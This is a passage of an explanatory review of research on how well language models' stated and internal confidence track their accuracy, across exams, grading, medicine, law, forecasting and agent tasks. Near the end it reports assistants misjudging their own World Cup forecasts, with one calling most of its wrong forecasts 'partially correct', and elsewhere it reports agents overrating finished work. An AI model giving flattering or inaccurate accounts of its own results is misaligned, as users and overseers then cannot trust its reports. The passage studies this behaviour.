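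The results for single models are also too unstable to guide a user. When Cacioli split the questions into random halves, a model's pattern across the six groups in one half barely predicted its pattern in the other (a typical correlation of 0.16). Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUROC was 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485 on natural science, but it made only seven errors in science, too few for a reliable estimate. A model's overall AUROC was much more stable, with a correlation between halves of 0.87 across models.

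How a model is asked for its confidence also matters. Twenty of the models had taken a separate test of 524 questions, in which they chose after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. How well a model's choices separated right answers from wrong ones did not correlate with the AUROC of its stated confidence on MMLU. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers, but its stated confidence had a respectable AUROC of 0.769. Three of Google's Gemma 3 models passed a validity check on the keep-or-withdraw test, but their stated confidence was close to useless, with AUROCs between 0.498 and 0.565. The two tests used different questions, so the format may not be the only cause.

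Smaller changes, such as rewording the prompt, also affect stated confidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compared prompts with equivalent meanings and found that changing the prompt alone moved between 4.0% and 9.1% of answers across an 80% confidence threshold.

The software that reads the replies can also distort the result. In the first version of Cacioli's study, GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, seemed to have an AUROC of 0.530. The software had entered 50 whenever it could not find a confidence value, which happened for 980 of the model's 1,500 answers. In the corrected version, which supplies all the other figures here, the model's AUROC is 0.800 on the answers that remain.

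### Better self-monitoring or fewer errors

AUROC can rise from one generation of a model to the next either because the new model gives low confidence to more of its errors, or because it no longer makes the errors to which the old model gave high confidence. Suppose a model states 99% for all its right answers and for eight of its ten errors, and 60% for the other two errors.

| | Errors stated at 99% | Errors stated at 60% | AUROC |
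|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 8 | 2 | 0.60 |
| New model that doubts more of its errors | 5 | 5 | 0.75 |
| New model that makes fewer confident errors | 2 | 2 | 0.75 |

Both new models have the same AUROC, but only one has become better at flagging mistakes. To tell such cases apart, Cacioli took the questions an older model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70 and checked how its successor handled them.

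| | Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 | Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall AUROC | 0.708 to 0.798 | 0.565 to 0.771 |
| Confident errors by the older model | 80 | 321 |
| Share that the newer model got right | 35.0% | 82.6% |
| Change in confidence on those still wrong | −7.9 points | −2.7 points |

Claude Opus improved mainly in self-monitoring. Opus 4.5 repeated most of the earlier model's confident errors, but its average stated confidence in them fell from 89.1 to 81.2. It was also less confident on the questions it now got right, so part of the change was general caution. But uniform caution alone would not have raised its AUROC.

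Gemma improved mainly by getting more answers right. Gemma 4 makes far fewer mistakes than Gemma 3, but it still states high confidence when it is wrong. On the 32 questions that Gemma 3 answered correctly and Gemma 4 got wrong, Gemma 4's stated confidence averaged 90.8. A model whose AUROC rose through better answers may lose that gain on harder questions that it can't answer.

### Grading students' answers

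Grading seems well suited to intuitive judgment, since a marking scheme sets out what a good answer contains. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide whether students' science answers met particular requirements. They compared three measures of confidence and averaged the results separately for small and large models on three datasets.

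| Measure of confidence | Average ECE | Range of AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, from 1 to 10 | 0.166 | 0.57 to 0.64 |
| Agreement among five verdicts | 0.229 | 0.54 to 0.58 |
| Token probability of the verdict | 0.235 | 0.56 to 0.66 |

Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error and needed only one verdict, while agreement needed five. But stated confidence was only modestly better than chance at identifying the wrong grades.

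The low calibration error of stated confidence is not very impressive, because a model can get a low ECE by keeping its confidence near its average accuracy, as Model A did in the earlier example. The best-calibrated model, GPT-oss-120B, mostly gave values that correspond to between 70% and 90%, and its accuracy was between 74% and 79%. Confidence measured by agreement between five verdicts was more extreme. All five agreed in 89.5% of cases, which counts as 100% confidence, although the models were right only about three-quarters of the time.

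Even in the best runs, a school could automatically accept only about 11% to 20% of grades if it wanted to keep errors to 5% or less. More reasoning made little difference. On chemistry answers, GPT-oss-120B's AUROC was 0.698 at its lowest reasoning setting and 0.690 at its highest.

### Medicine and law

Stated confidence can rank answers well and still be of little use. In a test on very rare diseases in *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), the confidence of two small models ranked answers at close to chance, while that of a 32-billion-parameter model ranked them well, with an AUROC of 0.905. But the larger model's calibration error (ECE) was 0.73, up from 0.42 on less rare diseases, and the models put the right disease first in at most 5% of cases.

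When a model gets few diagnoses right, even a perfect confidence ranking can't help much. If 5 of 100 diagnoses are right and a doctor accepts the 10 most confident ones, at least 5 of those 10 must be wrong. In practice, only 2% to 18% of the diagnoses in the models' most confident tenth were right, compared with 74% to 83% for systems that began by searching for matching diseases.

How informative stated confidence is also depends on the type of question. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tested two small models on questions about medical images. When a question needed several steps of clinical reasoning, the models' stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This fits the calculation account, though larger models may do better.

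Law is in Cacioli's best group, but some of the worst results also come from legal questions. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three consumer services 60 cases in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict and a confidence rating from 1 to 10.

| | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Perplexity | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 41 of 60 |
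| Wrong verdicts | 7 | 14 | 19 |
| Wrong verdicts with confidence of 9 or 10 | 4 | 9 | 19 |

Meta AI reported a confidence of at least 9 for every answer it got wrong, so its ratings gave no warning of its errors. The prompt may have contributed, since it instructed the services to rule like a justice of the Supreme Court of India and give a definitive verdict.

John and colleagues were especially interested in ten cases affected by a 2018 change in the law. They suspect that the many older judgments outweigh the newer rule in what models learn. That would be a typical wicked environment, where plentiful text consistently supports an outdated answer. The three services were least accurate on these cases, at 70%, 60% and 50%. But each got only one more case wrong than in a group of ten on damages and enforcement, which tested established principles. The idea is plausible, but a difference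 of one case is too small to support it.

### Rare facts

Models know less about obscure people and places than about famous ones, and their confidence doesn't fall far enough to match. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) divided a large set of factual questions into thirds by how often people view the relevant Wikipedia page. GPT-5 mini was wrong on about 40% of the questions in the most viewed third and 70% in the least viewed. GPT-4o mini was wrong on 46% and 79%. Both models were worse calibrated on the rare facts.

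The same pattern appears outside factual recall. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models were overconfident at the hardest of a task's four difficulty levels and underconfident at the easiest, where their stated confidence averaged 80.5% and their accuracy was 92.0%. When a model's confidence varies less across subjects than its accuracy, it will tend to be most overconfident in its weakest subjects.

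But a model can be poorly calibrated on rare facts and still discriminate well between its right and wrong answers. Zong and colleagues also told the models that "I don't know" would earn a partial reward and a wrong answer would lose a point. They later made the models guess at the questions they had declined, to see which ones the models would have got wrong.

| GPT-4o mini | Common facts | Rare facts |
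|---|---|---|
| Declined, of the questions it would have got wrong | 58.2% | 71.5% |
| Declined, of the questions it would have got right | 19.4% | 14.7% |

GPT-4o mini was better at withholding wrong answers about rare facts than about common ones. An unfamiliar name may be a useful cue that the model lacks the answer, much as an expert can notice that a case is unusual. GPT-5 mini did not show the same advantage. On rare facts, it mostly withheld more answers overall, both right and wrong.

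Results for stated confidence on the same collection of questions vary widely between models. Zong and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.172 for GPT-5 mini from stated confidence alone. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.59 for ordinary assistants and 0.71 for reasoning models, with AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.68 respectively.

### Misconceptions and familiar names

The evidence only partly supports the expectation that popular misconceptions produce confident errors that a model repeats every time. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* examined nine errors by a DeepSeek model and eight by Claude Sonnet, and sampled three more answers to each question. All three repeated the mistake for four of the DeepSeek errors and two of the Sonnet errors, including a false account of where the ambulance originated. For the other 11 errors, at least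 one new answer differed, which would have given a careful user some warning.

In the same study, agreement among answers was the least informative confidence measure for both models, although its AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790 were still fairly good. Stated confidence can also be somewhat useful on misconceptions, as it was for GPT-4.1 mini even before any special training.

Familiarity can mislead a model even when no one has written down the false claim. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) studied multiple-choice questions whose options were names of varying fame. Models were right 45% of the time when they chose a little-known name and 3% of the time when they chose a very famous one, yet their average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 throughout. When the correct answer was "none of the above", models chose it 11% of the time and the most famous name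 34%.

An accuracy of 3% suggests that famous names were mostly wrong options in these questions, so ordinary questions would show a smaller effect. The result still matches Kahneman and Klein's warning that a wrong intuition feels the same as a right one. A famous name is easy to recognise, but that is no evidence that it answers the question.

### Whether a model's confidence reflects its own limits

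Like the professionals Kahneman and Klein describe, models have fractionated expertise. Their accuracy varies by subject, and the reliability of their confidence varies separately. GPT-5.4 had similar accuracy on Cacioli's applied questions (88%) and formal ones (84%), but the AUROC of its confidence was 0.818 on the applied questions and only 0.539 on the formal ones. A user who had learned to rely on its confidence in professional subjects would have no warning that its confidence is much less informative in logic.

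A model's confidence can give that warning only if it reflects the model's own strengths and weaknesses. Moran and Whiting (2026) tested this in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* by asking 20 models whether they could answer each of several thousand questions. They then looked at cases where one model said yes and another said no. If confidence reflected self-knowledge, the model that said yes should have done better. On factual questions its advantage was tiny, and it vanished when they compared models of similar overall accuracy.

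Different models' confidence seems to reflect a similar rough estimate of which questions are hard. On general knowledge, the average confidence of all the models predicted GPT-4o's correctness slightly better (AUROC 0.751) than GPT-4o's own repeated judgments did (0.731). The gap was wider in mathematics, at 0.742 versus 0.630. In law, Gemini Flash's judgments of its own ability were slightly worse than chance, at 0.474.

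Mathematics was only an apparent exception. Differences in confidence between models did predict which one would succeed, but Moran and Whiting traced this to reasoning models, which often solved the problem while deciding whether they could. Confidence based on a worked solution is not intuitive confidence in the sense used here.

A shared idea of difficulty is still useful for identifying which questions are risky for models in general. But it is a poor guide to choosing between two models, and it could mislead anyone using a model with unusual gaps or specialist training. However, most of the test's comparisons used a single yes or no, and a numerical confidence might reveal differences that this hides.

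## Forecasts and long tasks, where outcomes are uncertain or late

A forecaster can be calibrated even about events that nobody can predict, such as the share prices discussed earlier. Suppose that 40% of a set of yes-or-no questions will turn out "yes", and no available evidence shows which ones. A model that gives each a 40% chance of "yes" is perfectly calibrated. If it has to pick an answer, it should always say "no" with 60% confidence, and it will be right 60% of the time. An unpredictable subject is therefore an excuse for low accuracy but not for overconfidence.

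A forecaster can express the same view as the probability that an event will happen or as confidence in a chosen answer. A 10% chance that a bill will pass is the same forecast as 90% confidence that it won't, so anyone who scores forecasts has to know which number the forecaster gave.

### A test that confused two kinds of number

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five leading models of the time on KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on events such as elections and sports matches. Nel used only questions that resolved after October 1, 2025, so that no model would have learned the answers in training. The models answered between 64% and 69% of the questions correctly. Their reported expected calibration errors ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2. Nel concludes that calibration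 was poor and that extended reasoning made it worse.

Most of those ECEs are unreliable because the prompt was ambiguous. It asked each model to answer "yes" or "no" and then to state its confidence that the answer was "yes". But it also said that a model that was 70% confident should be correct about 70% of the time, which sounds like confidence in whichever answer it gave. A model that followed the first instruction literally would state a number below 50 nearly every time it answered "no".

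| | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Published ECE | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 73.7% | 64.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 79.4% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 80.1% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 81.7% | 65.7% |

GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once, so it was evidently rating its confidence in its own answers. The scoring, however, treated a "no" with 95% confidence as a 95% chance of "yes". This is why one of the paper's tables puts GPT-5.2's accuracy at 34% when its confidence was above 90%, while another implies 72%. GPT-5.2 gave 196 right answers, but the "right answers" in the first table add up to 121, which is the number of events that happened. The 34% is therefore the share of events in that confidence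 range that happened. Claude mostly followed the literal instruction, and the other three models seem to have mixed the two readings.

The average confidence figures are more reliable, because they count a 5% chance of "yes" as 95% confidence in "no". By this measure, all five models were overconfident by 4.5 to 16 percentage points. GPT-5.2's gap was 14.8 points, so its true ECE is at least 0.148, but it may be far below 0.395. When the models were more than 90% confident, they were right 68% to 85% of the time.

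The models were also only slightly more confident in their right forecasts than in their wrong ones. The gap, calculated from the published averages, was 2 to 7 points. A small gap is expected when events are unpredictable.

Two of Nel's other conclusions are in doubt. The same mix-up affects the scores behind the paper's claim that every model except Claude did worse than a constant forecast of 40%. The three models that Nel describes as using extended or enhanced reasoning do have the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy, but the reasoning may not be the cause. These models come from different companies and differ in many other ways, and the prompt told all five models to reason before answering. Because of that prompt, KalshiBench also doesn't strictly measure intuitive confidence.

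### What models forecast unaided

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, came closer to measuring intuition. They gave six models 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, and asked for the probability of each event. The models saw only the question and couldn't search the web. On events after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, while always forecasting the average frequency would have scored about 0.216. So their unaided forecasts contained a little information. Newer versions did no better than older ones.

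Murphy's formula shows how one Claude Opus model's forecasts differed between older events, which the model might have read about in training, and newer ones.

| | Events up to the end of 2024 | Events after June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

On the newer events, the model was worse at separating what happened from what didn't, but its probabilities were better calibrated. The two periods contain different questions and the margins of error overlap, so the change may be smaller than it looks. Still, its direction fits a model that knows less about new events and moves its forecasts closer to the average. The four Claude models' errors were also more correlated on the newer events (0.75, up from 0.53).

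Models forecast much better with current information. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) had ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life, with and without web search, and hid the market price from them. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was about 59% worse than the market's without search and 7% worse with it. Search improved every model's overall score, but it made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time point. GPT-5.2's forecasts on politics almost matched the market without search, and search made them much worse.

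The study also suggests that a model's disagreement with a market deserves more attention when the price is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%. In the 303 cases where Claude differed from the price by more than 20 points, Claude's side won 81% of the time when the price was between 40% and 60%, but only 20% of the time when it was below 10% or above 90%. Lee and colleagues give no margins of error, and the same market can appear several times in these counts. But the pattern is plausible, since a price near 50% often means that traders have little information.

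### Whether AI systems forecast as well as the best people

ForecastBench is an ongoing benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably caught up. A test for a difference in accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. P-values this high are compatible with equal accuracy but don't prove it.

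None of this measures a model's intuition. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters what it finds. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final number. A chatbot asked for a quick probability skips these steps.

The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Newer systems answered different questions, so comparing them with the superforecasters depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the people in the 2024 round worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally do better in teams. The institute planned to collect new human predictions in the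 fall of 2026.

Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline by regularly having a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best bots answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 17.7 and 20.0 points per question in the first two quarters of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last lead is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals' large lead in earlier rounds, which Good Judgment had cited as evidence against parity, has therefore almost disappeared. The best individual forecasters may still be ahead, since professionals took the top four places when Metaculus ranked people and bots individually.

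A second dispute concerns copying market prices. Half of the questions on ForecastBench come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and forecasters receive a recent price with each one. Good Judgment points out that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In the forum post *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting the price unchanged. Perfect forecasts score 100 on the index.

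| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeats the price it was given | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The baseline models scored much higher when they were given the price, but they would have done better still by repeating it. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The criticism is therefore fair for most entries. It is weaker against Cassi, which came closest along with the superforecasters, who also saw the prices. A forecast near the price also doesn't prove copying, because a good forecaster with the same evidence would often reach a similar number.

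The 51.5 is a better guide to unaided models than the top scores are, but it is a median across many models, and a strong one may score higher. In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, the computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on a smaller sample of ForecastBench questions. Without search, tools or the market price, it scored 67.8 on market questions. A system built around the same model, which searched step by step and combined five attempts, scored 77.1. The market price alone scored 81.5. Unlike the scores in the table above, these aren't adjusted for difficulty, so scores can be meaningfully compared only within each study.

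### How resolved questions supply the missing feedback

Tetlock's experts had to wait years to learn whether they were right. A model can train on thousands of forecasts in a few days if developers use questions that have already resolved and whose answers the model has never seen. After each forecast, software compares the model's answer with the outcome and uses a scoring rule to calculate the reward.

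Such training seems to work well. Murphy describes one project in which a 32-billion-parameter model trained on resolved questions outperformed a 235-billion-parameter model without that training. Another project generated more than 50,000 questions from old news articles and used them to train 8-billion-parameter models, which matched general models more than ten times as large.

Questions that have already been resolved are useful only if the system can't see the answers. A web search can easily return an article written after the date of the forecast. When Murphy deliberately let the system see later information, its score on market questions rose from 84.2 to 91.1, with the market price available in both cases. A developer who missed such a leak would think the system much better than it was, and training might teach it to look for answers instead of forecasting.

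Developers can also leave the model alone and correct its numbers afterwards. The usual method is Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated probabilities to observed frequencies. If p is the stated probability and q the corrected one, the curve is:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p))

The developer chooses a and b to fit past outcomes. Changing a moves all the forecasts up or down. Setting b above 1 moves them away from 50%, which corrects underconfidence, while setting it below 1 moves them towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence.

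*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches the news, combines several forecasts and has another model investigate where they disagree. The system's forecasts were too cautious. Setting a to 0 and b to about 1.73 turns a stated 60% into 67% and a stated 80% into 92%, and this lowered the system's Brier score on ForecastBench questions from 0.1140 to 0.1076. A correction works best when it is fitted to past questions that resemble the new ones. Fitting the curve to other questions from the same set lowered the score to 0.1071, but fitting it to a different set lowered it only to 0.1104.

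The same correction would have made the models on KalshiBench worse, because they were already too confident. The direction of the error can differ between tests. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested four web-searching assistants on forecasts of all 104 matches of the tournament. All four were underconfident, with ECEs between 0.068 and 0.116. This was partly because their probabilities followed the betting odds almost exactly, and favourites won more often than the odds implied. None had a better Brier score than the odds.

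Platt scaling barely changed the scores of Murphy's full system, which had little left to correct. It helped more when Gemini forecast unaided and relied on general base rates that didn't fit the particular question. In that case, fitting a separate curve to each source of questions raised the overall score from 65.3 to 68.0. A single curve for all sources, like other rescaling, leaves the AUROC unchanged.

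Past outcomes can also show how much weight to give a model's forecast when another forecast already exists. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) compared four models' forecasts with those of markets, groups of human forecasters and statistical methods on 4,974 questions. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts. But combining the two, with weights learned from earlier questions, improved on the existing forecasts by 3.35%, because the models sometimes made different errors from the existing forecasts.

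Showing the models the existing forecast cut the value they added by about half. A model's forecast is therefore more useful as a second opinion if you ask for it before mentioning the market price.

### Whether agents know when they will succeed

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Its confidence that it will succeed is also a forecast, of its own work. The agent can inspect the task and track its progress, so this might seem easier than forecasting an election.

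Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks that each required changes to an existing software project. One copy of a model did the task, and other copies estimated its chance of success before, during and after the work. Those other copies could read the project's files but couldn't run its tests.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
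|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after the work, when told to look for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success, and their estimates barely distinguished the tasks they solved from those they failed. For every model, the estimates made before the work were slightly more informative than those made after seeing it finished, although none of the differences was statistically significant with only 100 tasks.

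Finished work can mislead a model about whether it succeeded. In one task, which was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the model gave a 45% chance of success before the work and correctly identified the main risk as not knowing the exact name of a setting in other software. After reading the finished code, which looked sensible, it gave 82%, but the code failed. Kahneman and Klein describe the same weakness in people, whose confidence depends heavily on how coherent a story is.

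Doubts during the work weren't informative either. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% when a quarter of the work was done to 17% when three-quarters was done, but it fell about as much on tasks that Claude went on to solve as on those it failed. Telling the models to look for bugs made them less overconfident. It lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by a similar amount on solved and failed tasks, but lowered the other two models' estimates somewhat more on failed tasks.

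Kaddour and colleagues also applied Platt scaling to the estimates that GPT-5.2-Codex made after the work, which reduced their ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. The scaling curve was probably fitted to the same tasks it was tested on, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically have an ECE of about 0.04 by chance on 100 tasks. In any case, with an AUROC of 0.58, the corrected estimates must mostly lie close to the average success rate of 35%. A manager could use them to plan for about 65 failures in 100 tasks, but not to decide which pieces of code to check.

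These models date from late 2025. Newer ones solve many more such tasks, so their estimates will be closer to the truth even if they are no better at predicting their own failures.

Training on outcomes can improve an agent's estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, state at every step how likely it was to complete the whole task. The tasks took place in two text-based game worlds and a simulated online shop. Hathidara scored each estimate against the final outcome with a proper scoring rule. On recorded attempts, the AUROC of the stated confidence rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. When the model trained on its own live attempts in one of the game worlds, its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

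Part of the gain came from the number of steps taken and the length of the model's output, which predict failure fairly well in these tasks, with AUROCs of about 0.8 or more even without the stated confidence. After Hathidara removed the influence of both, the trained confidence still had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.81, compared with roughly chance before training. In the live tests, the agent mainly learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

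Models may already contain the information needed for better estimates. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted agents' success on programming and database tasks from the agents' internal activations. This consistently worked better than methods based on the agents' text and token probabilities.

### When the agent reports on its own work

Research is even harder to judge, because feedback on it is late and partly a matter of opinion. A program can be tested within minutes, but a researcher may wait months to learn whether others find a result convincing. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers who had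 written the original papers rejected both results. Among other failures, the agents repeatedly misjudged what counts as publishable. This gap between engineering ability and research judgment resembles the fractionated expertise of human professionals, although two projects are too few to show how common it is.

Models can also misreport their own performance when they know the outcome. After each World Cup match, Ding and colleagues gave the assistants the final score and asked whether their forecast had been correct, partially correct or incorrect. When the outcome it had rated most likely didn't happen, Gemini called its forecast incorrect 86% of the time. ChatGPT did so 36% of the time and called its forecast partially correct 55% of the time.

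## The gap between internal signals and stated confidence

A model's internal signals often separate its right answers from its wrong ones better than its stated confidence does. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, answered 1,000 trivia questions and stated its confidence in each answer. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance. A score based on how widely the model's probability was spread over possible first tokens reached 0.701, and a classifier using the model's activations reached 0.805.

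Models often carry information that predicts their errors, and some of it affects what they do. But researchers usually need an answer key to find that information, and in some tests stated confidence has predicted errors better. So it is only partly right to conclude from results like those above, as some researchers have, that a model knows when it is likely to be wrong but doesn't say so.

### Early tests of self-assessment

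In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested two ways for a model to judge itself. In the first, they show the model its own answer to a question and ask whether the answer is true or false. They use the probability the model gives to "True" as its confidence. In the second, they add a small extra output to the model and train it to predict, from the question alone, whether the model will answer correctly. Both are internal signals because the model never writes its confidence as a number.

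In the study's largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, the "True" probabilities helped separate right answers from wrong ones on tasks such as trivia, arithmetic and coding. They were well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples, and the judgments improved when the model first saw several of its other answers to the same question. The second method worked well on the kinds of question used in training. An output trained only on trivia also helped identify the mathematics and coding questions that the model could answer, but it was poorly calibrated on them.

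Kadavath and colleagues pointed out that an output trained to predict a model's success might learn how hard questions are in general rather than what that particular model knows. They compared two models of similar ability that had trained on different text, and found them only somewhat better at predicting their own success than each other's. This fits Moran and Whiting's later finding that different models' confidence mostly reflects a shared estimate of difficulty.

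A year later, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared internal signals with stated numbers in five assistants trained on human preferences. Several companies didn't let users see token probabilities, so the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and measured how many agreed. Their "model probability" is therefore a semantic confidence. The table gives the calibration error (ECE) on science exam questions.

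| | Agreement among ten answers | Stated confidence, one guess | Stated confidence, best of four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

People often cite this paper for the claim that stated confidence is better calibrated than a model's own probabilities. On these questions, asking for a confidence number improved calibration a little for three models and worsened it for both Claude models. The large gains came from asking for four guesses with a probability for each. On trivia, asking for one guess was enough for a large gain, and GPT-4's expected calibration error fell from 0.078 to 0.024.

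The stated numbers were hardly better at picking out errors. Tian and colleagues measured this by keeping only the most confident answers and averaging their accuracy over every possible cut-off. On the science questions, asking for four guesses raised this score slightly for ChatGPT and lowered it for the other four models. Claude 1's score fell from 0.786 to 0.667.

### How closely the two kinds of confidence agree

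The models from 2023 are obsolete, but newer work confirms that internal and stated confidence are only loosely related. Zhang and colleagues tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on ten tasks. In eight of them, the model chose from a fixed set of answers and rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared this rating with the probability the model gave its chosen answer.

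On single items, the average correlation between internal signals and stated confidence was 0.135, so one measure accounts for only about 2% (0.135 squared) of the variation in the other. Averaging both measures over each combination of task, model and prompt before correlating them gave a much higher figure, 0.483. A developer who looked only at averages would therefore overestimate the link for any one answer, and users have to decide about one answer at a time.

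Stated confidence was also less well calibrated after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Its ECE was 0.191 in base models and 0.287 in their tuned versions, which fits the other evidence that post-training raises confidence. However, its correlation with internal confidence didn't weaken. It was 0.118 in base models and 0.172 in tuned ones, a difference that was not quite significant. The prompts also differed somewhat between the two groups, because the base models needed two worked examples to answer in the right format.

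Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel" from the model's internal confidence to the user. The channel loses information when different internal states lead to the same stated number. Suppose an internal signal sorts 100 answers into four groups of 25, in which 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the answers are right.

| What the user sees | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The internal signal, with four levels | 0.80 |
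| "95%" for the two best groups, "90%" for the other two | 0.74 |
| "95%" for the three best groups, "90%" for the worst | 0.68 |
| "95%" for every answer | 0.50 |

In the second row, only half of the answers given 90% confidence are right. A record of past answers could correct that number, but it can't distinguish between groups of answers with the same stated confidence.

Across the models and prompts in the study, when stated confidence varied more, it correlated more strongly with internal confidence, but the numerical differences between the two were also larger. Prompts had limited effects. Criticism, praise and even irrelevant text all raised stated confidence and weakened its link to the internal signal, while telling a model to report its internal probabilities made no significant difference.

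Even so, a model's stated confidence can be useful. In a small test, Zhang and colleagues took 16 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 nano. Choosing the most common answer got 73.1% of questions right. Weighting each answer by the model's stated confidence raised this to 75.3% with a three-level scale and 78.3% with a scale from 0 to 10.

Stated confidence is probably not a single quantity either. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* asked five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, for their confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. The correlations between these measures were at most 0.25, and one was slightly negative. When the models chose between answering and passing, a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so answering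 was the better choice whenever the chance of being right was above two-thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

### Reading and changing a model's activations

To find out why the two kinds of confidence differ, researchers look inside the network. At each layer, the network represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called its activations. A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights that best predict something they already know, such as whether the model answered correctly, then test the probe on new questions. The weights define a direction, and moving the activations in that direction raises the probe's prediction.

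Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

A probe can show that activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it. Steering tests whether the network uses it by changing the activations while the model runs. To steer confidence, researchers take the average activations from cases where the model stated high confidence, subtract the average from low-confidence cases, and add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations. If the model then states higher numbers, adding the difference has a causal effect on its stated confidence.

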